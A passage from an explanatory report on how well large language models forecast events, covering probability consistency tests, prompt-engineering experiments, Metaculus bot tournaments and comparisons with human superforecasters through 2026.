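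PaLM 2 was one of the 12 models, so a difference in models can't fully explain the contrast. The prompt is a more likely cause. Schoenegger and colleagues told the models to write out their reasons before giving a number, and asking for a rationale also raised the probabilities PaLM 2 gave in Pratt and colleagues' second test. The questions and the version of PaLM 2 may also have differed. A lean towards low or high probabilities therefore seems to depend on the combination of model and prompt, so a result from one prompt may not carry over to another.

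Asking about opposite events is a better test of such a lean because it doesn't depend on how many events happen. A model that tends to agree with any statement would give pairs of probabilities that add up to more than 1, whereas PaLM 2's added up to less. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, ran this test on a larger scale. They measured each mismatch by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against both forecasts:

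$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the probability given to the event and $b$ the probability given to its opposite. A pair fails if $V$ is at least 0.01, which is roughly what results from giving one outcome 50% and the other 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the early models trained to reason at length before answering, failed on 58% of pairs based on questions from forecasting platforms and 52% of pairs based on news articles. PaLM 2's average forecasts of 25% and 60% give a $V$ of about 0.024, so they would also fail.

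A model can fail this check without forecasting badly, and a forecaster who always says 50% passes it perfectly. Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, larger mismatches went with worse Brier scores on the platform questions (a correlation of 0.60) but better ones on the news questions (−0.36). When they adjusted forecasts from a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove mismatches, accuracy did not reliably improve.

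Results for newer models depend on the test. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which introduced the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, reports excellent consistency for most models when an event has several possible outcomes and only one can occur. This is probably easier if the model sees all the outcomes together, because it can make its probabilities add up.

Models still give inconsistent probabilities when asked about an event and its opposite separately. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a news search tool and asked it such pairs of questions. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but the average squared mismatch was 0.047, equivalent to each pair missing that total by about 22 percentage points. This measure, like Paleka and colleagues', gives the size of the mismatch but not its direction, so neither result shows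 whether other models share PaLM 2's tendency to give low probabilities.

Yuan and colleagues then trained a second model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and revise them together. This cut the mismatch by 89% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Adjusting the numbers until they were consistent improved the score by only 2.8%, and training the second model without the written reasoning improved it by 2.7%. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from using the reasoning to decide which forecast to change.

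## Later evidence: prompt experiments and forecasting tournaments

The 2024 experiment tested one model on too few events to detect a modest benefit. In 2025 Schoenegger and colleagues reported a broader test in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. The team included Tetlock and Mellers, who had led the Good Judgment Project.

### Thirty-eight prompts on four models

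The researchers wrote a control prompt that asked only for a probability, much like the Basic prompt, and 37 variations, most of which changed one thing. They tried all 38 prompts on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The 100 yes-or-no questions came from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with people. The questions resolved in December 2024, months after the models' training cutoffs, and the models had no access to news.

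The researchers planned two analyses in advance. These are the changes in Brier score for the prompts closest to the 2024 strategies and a few others, where a minus sign means that the prompt beat the control:

| Prompt | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Ask how many of 100 similar cases would happen | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Start from a base rate, then adjust | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | −0.016 |
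| List pros and cons | −0.009 | −0.014 |
| Repeat the question first | −0.006 | −0.011 |
| Short superforecaster persona | −0.001 | −0.006 |
| Break the event into parts | +0.007 | +0.002 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | +0.025 |
| Propose several answers, then pick one | +0.033 | +0.028 |

The main analysis accounted for some questions being easier than others and some models forecasting better than others. A simpler analysis treated every forecast as independent, which overstates statistical significance because the four models often make the same mistake on a question. The first two prompts in the table, both of which use base rates, significantly improved forecasts in the simpler analysis, even after a correction for the number of prompts tested. In the main analysis, only the last two prompts differed significantly from the control, and both made forecasts worse.

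The published table for the main analysis appears to understate the evidence for base rates. The first prompt has a z-ratio of −2.563, which gives a p-value of 0.010. That means a gap this large would have a 1% chance of occurring if the prompt made no difference. Correcting for 37 comparisons raises the p-value to 0.128. The table lists 0.128 as the uncorrected value and 0.774 as the corrected one, so the researchers seem to have applied the correction twice. A p-value of 0.128 still isn't significant, but it is stronger evidence of an effect than 0.774 would be.

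However, some of the apparent benefit had little to do with base rates. In the simpler analysis, 25 of the 37 variations beat the control, including one that only asked the model to repeat the question. Every variation was compared with the same control forecasts, so if a few of those were bad by chance, almost every variation would have looked good. The two base-rate prompts beat the prompt that repeated the question by only 0.005 and 0.008.

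The average level of the forecasts probably affected the scores too, as Pratt and colleagues would have expected. The control's forecasts averaged 45%. The five prompts with the highest averages, 47% to 48%, all scored worse than the control in the main analysis, and the five with the lowest, around 43%, all scored better. If 35% of the questions resolved "yes", lowering every control forecast by 2.5 percentage points would have improved the control's score by about 0.005, less than half of what either base-rate prompt gained.

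It is odd that the Bayesian prompt hurt accuracy, because to a human forecaster it is nearly the same as the second prompt in the table. The Bayesian prompt instructed the model to start with a prior probability and update it on specific information, while the second prompt instructed it to start with a historical frequency and adjust for the circumstances. The Bayesian wording produced bolder forecasts, which averaged 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the control. Bold forecasts score badly when a model has little information about the outcome, and these models averaged a Brier score of about 0.216, not much better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

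### How the results compare with 2024

No strategy reliably beat a plain request in either study. Breaking events into parts did not help in either, though the harm in 2025 was small enough to be noise. The superforecaster persona had almost no effect in 2025, whereas the longer paragraph used in the 2024 study made PaLM 2's forecasts worse.

The two studies' results differ most on base rates, which seemed to help slightly in 2025 and to hurt in 2024. But most of the 2024 harm came from the superforecaster paragraph, and the results don't rule out a true gain of about 0.01 from the base-rate steps themselves. The 2025 prompt also included instructions for using the base rate, which the 2024 chain lacked. Because the models and questions changed too, comparing the studies can't show which difference mattered.

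### Longer prompts and reasoning models

Single instructions might be too weak to matter, so Schoenegger and colleagues next tried 18 longer prompts on the same questions. They combined the more promising instructions, used prompt-writing tools from OpenAI and Anthropic, and borrowed prompts from earlier forecasting studies. They added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini.

None of the 18 prompts significantly improved accuracy. The best one combined all the promising techniques from research on people, including base rates, pros and cons, and imagined successes and failures. It gained 0.009 in the main analysis. Starting from a base rate and reasoning step by step had each gained 0.011 alone, but together they gained nothing. If both effects had been real and independent, the combination should have done better, especially since it was tested on the same questions. The reasoning prompt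 from Halawi and colleagues' system did slightly worse than the control, which fits their finding that it added almost nothing. The reasoning models responded to the prompts much as the other models did.

One prompt, written by superforecasters, made forecasts clearly worse in the main analysis, raising the score by 0.023. In the simpler analysis, the increase was 0.016 and was not significant after correction. The prompt asked for the odds of the event, then for two or three related statements that would change those odds if true, then for new odds given each statement, and then for a final answer. The final step may be partly responsible, because it asked for an odds ratio but also for a number between 0 and 100. Odds of one to three mean a 25% chance, so a model that wrote 33 would have made an arithmetic error rather than an error of judgment. Forecasts made with this prompt averaged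 50%, well above the usual level.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compared a direct question with a prompt that presented the forecast as part of a fictional story. The models did worse with the story, even though they had the same news articles in both cases.

### Letting a program search for the prompt

People may be bad at guessing which wording suits a model. In *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* (2025), Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, used a program to search for better prompts. It drafted 25 prompts, tested them on 112 open Metaculus questions, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to alter and combine the five best. Once the program had gone through 100 prompts, Wilson tested the best ones on 230 other questions. Every prompt came with a summary of recent news.

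Because the questions were still open, Wilson scored each forecast $p$ against the Metaculus crowd's forecast $c$:

$$100\left[c(\log_2 p + 1) + (1-c)(\log_2(1-p) + 1)\right]$$

Higher is better, and a constant 50% scores zero. On the 230 questions, copying the crowd exactly would have scored 38.8, the maximum. These are the results, with 90% margins of error:

| Model | Standard prompt | Best optimized prompt |
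|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 ± 8.0 | 11.7 ± 4.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 ± 6.3 | 21.5 ± 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 ± 3.9 | 18.1 ± 3.5 |

The smallest model improved the most, while DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, did not improve. The best prompts for GPT-4.1 relied heavily on having the model argue against itself, which is similar to the Both Sides strategy. These prompts also improved the scores of two other OpenAI models but worsened those of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

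The standard prompt in this experiment already told the model to consider the status quo, describe a scenario for each outcome and write a rationale. Wilson's test therefore compared one set of forecasting advice with another, so it can't show whether advice works better than no advice.

Scoring against the crowd also penalizes forecasts that differ from the crowd's, even when they are closer to the truth. If the crowd says 80%, a forecast of 80% scores 27.8 points and a forecast of 95% scores 7.6. The program may therefore have found prompts that imitate a crowd rather than predict events. A live test in autumn 2025 supports that worry. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of the site's research, reports that GPT-4.1 averaged 2.76 points per question with the optimized prompt and 4.71 with the standard one, over about 350 questions. In spring 2026, though, a GPT-4.1 bot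 with an optimized prompt ranked seventh among 65 of Metaculus's own bots, ahead of some with much newer models. GPT-4.1 with the standard prompt was not in the top twelve. Both results are hard to interpret because their margins of error are several points either way.

### Techniques inside a system that searches

Prompts that ask for a single answer leave out much of what superforecasters do, such as gathering evidence and revising a forecast in response. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a scaffold that has the model do both. At each of up to ten steps, the model chose a search or a data lookup, read the results and updated a short record of its current probability, its confidence, the main evidence on each side and the open questions.

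Murphy then removed the record but kept the searching. He compared the two versions on 400 ForecastBench questions, scoring each as $100(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}})$. On this scale, a constant 50% forecast earns 50 and a perfect forecaster earns 100. Keeping the record raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 3.0 points, from 70.2, and Gemini 3 Flash's by 2.0. GPT-5.4 scored 0.4 points lower with the record, a difference small enough to be chance. Murphy does not know why the models differed.

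Most of the benefit came on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where the prompt included the crowd's current forecast. On these questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9 without the record and 84.2 with it. Copying the crowd would have scored 81.5, so without the record, the model's research made its forecasts worse than the ones it was given. Writing down the evidence on both sides may have stopped the model from overreacting to whatever it read last, though Murphy suggests it could also have led to better searches.

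The same experiments bear on three other techniques:

- Supplying a base rate for each type of question about published data series made almost no difference, because the model found better data by searching.
- Averaging more runs improved accuracy. Each run searched separately and could find different evidence, unlike the eight nearly identical answers in the 2024 study.
- A formal Bayesian procedure, in which the model estimated how likely the evidence would be under each outcome, scored lower than letting the model revise its probability informally.

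Murphy ran these tests on past questions, limiting searches by date and using a second model to screen out later information. A check still flagged 1.5% of the remaining search results. Such leaks matter more for the absolute scores than for the comparison between the two versions.

### What tournaments reveal about techniques

Tournaments avoid leaks because nobody knows the answers yet, but they compare whole systems. A winning bot may have a better model, better news and a better prompt.

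Metaculus has run tournaments for forecasting bots since 2024. It enters its own simple bots, which run one news search, submit the same prompt five times and combine the answers. In the second quarter of 2025 the best of these bots came second, and Metaculus concluded that models mattered more than prompts. The bots' success shows that elaborate scaffolds were unnecessary at the time. It isn't evidence that superforecaster advice is useless, because the bots used essentially the same prompt as Wilson's control, which includes advice about the status quo and opposing scenarios.

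Scaffolded bots have since overtaken Metaculus's own bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, and for the first time none of Metaculus's own reached the top ten. Metaculus's best bot, which used GPT-5.1, came 18th, according to its *FutureEval Spring Results*.

Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. In autumn 2025 the five best scaffolded bots beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question, while new models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, new models would take roughly six to twelve months to close the gap. The estimate is probably too high, since the five best bots in any tournament are likely to include some lucky ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialized forecasting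 systems.

*FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* (grace_mclain, 2026) gives some hints about which parts of a scaffold matter. It covers 39 bot developers from the autumn 2025 tournament, 29 of whom won prizes. Among the top 15 winners, 40% (about six developers) said they calculated base rates rigorously, against 7% (about one) of the lower half. The survey examined many features, so chance could easily have produced at least one gap this large. Winners also made about 28 calls to a language model per question, while the others made seven. Careful developers may do all of these things, so it is hard to tell which of them helps.

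The survey offers little support for the Crowd strategy. One winner called using several personas a mistake, and Metaculus found little or no benefit from them in two small tests. 86% of winners averaged several forecasts in some way, and combining forecasts from different models was much more popular than using personas. Combining models is closer to a human crowd than having one model play several experts, because different models are less likely to share the same errors.

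The spring 2026 survey had 58 responses, and Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* compared 48 of them with tournament results. The main theme in the developers' advice was that simplicity beats complexity. This advice fits poorly with the success of scaffolds, and Metaculus' *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers Spring 2026* warns that many respondents had not tested their claims.

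Cassi, a company whose bot came sixth that spring, uses a form of decomposition. Its system generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves and filters recent information, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and gives a final answer. The sub-questions direct the research, whereas PaLM 2 had to generate sequences of events from its training data. Decomposition may work better when each part leads to new evidence, but no published result shows how Cassi's system performs without its sub-questions, so its ranking can't confirm this.

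### How close AI systems are to the best human forecasters

The best systems now score about as well as top human forecasters on the main public tests. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Cassi's system ranked highest, and if it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, that probability was 14% to 16%, so the case for parity is weaker.

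The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with forecasts on later questions. It acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark's 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the dispute, but the objection is sound because teamwork and frequent updating are two of superforecasters' main advantages.

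Good Judgment also asks whether the leading systems do more than repeat market prices. Murphy's results suggest this was a fair question, at least for earlier versions. On 200 questions from markets and forecasting platforms in late 2025, Cassi's system scored 82.0, barely above the 81.5 from copying the crowd. The institute reports that Cassi has improved its system since January 2026 and that the system now ranks above the superforecasters' median forecast on this type of question.

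Metaculus uses a current human baseline. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots, which cannot see their forecasts, and Metaculus compares the combined forecast of the professionals with that of the ten best bots. A negative score means that the bots did worse:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
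| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports the summer result. The professionals' tiny lead has a p-value of 0.935, so it is no evidence that they were better, though it doesn't prove that the two sides were equal either. A score of −0.26 with that p-value implies a 95% margin of error of about six points in each direction, which is consistent with a modest advantage for either side but not with a gap like the one in 2025. Individual professionals still did well, taking the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots together, compared with the top nine in the spring.
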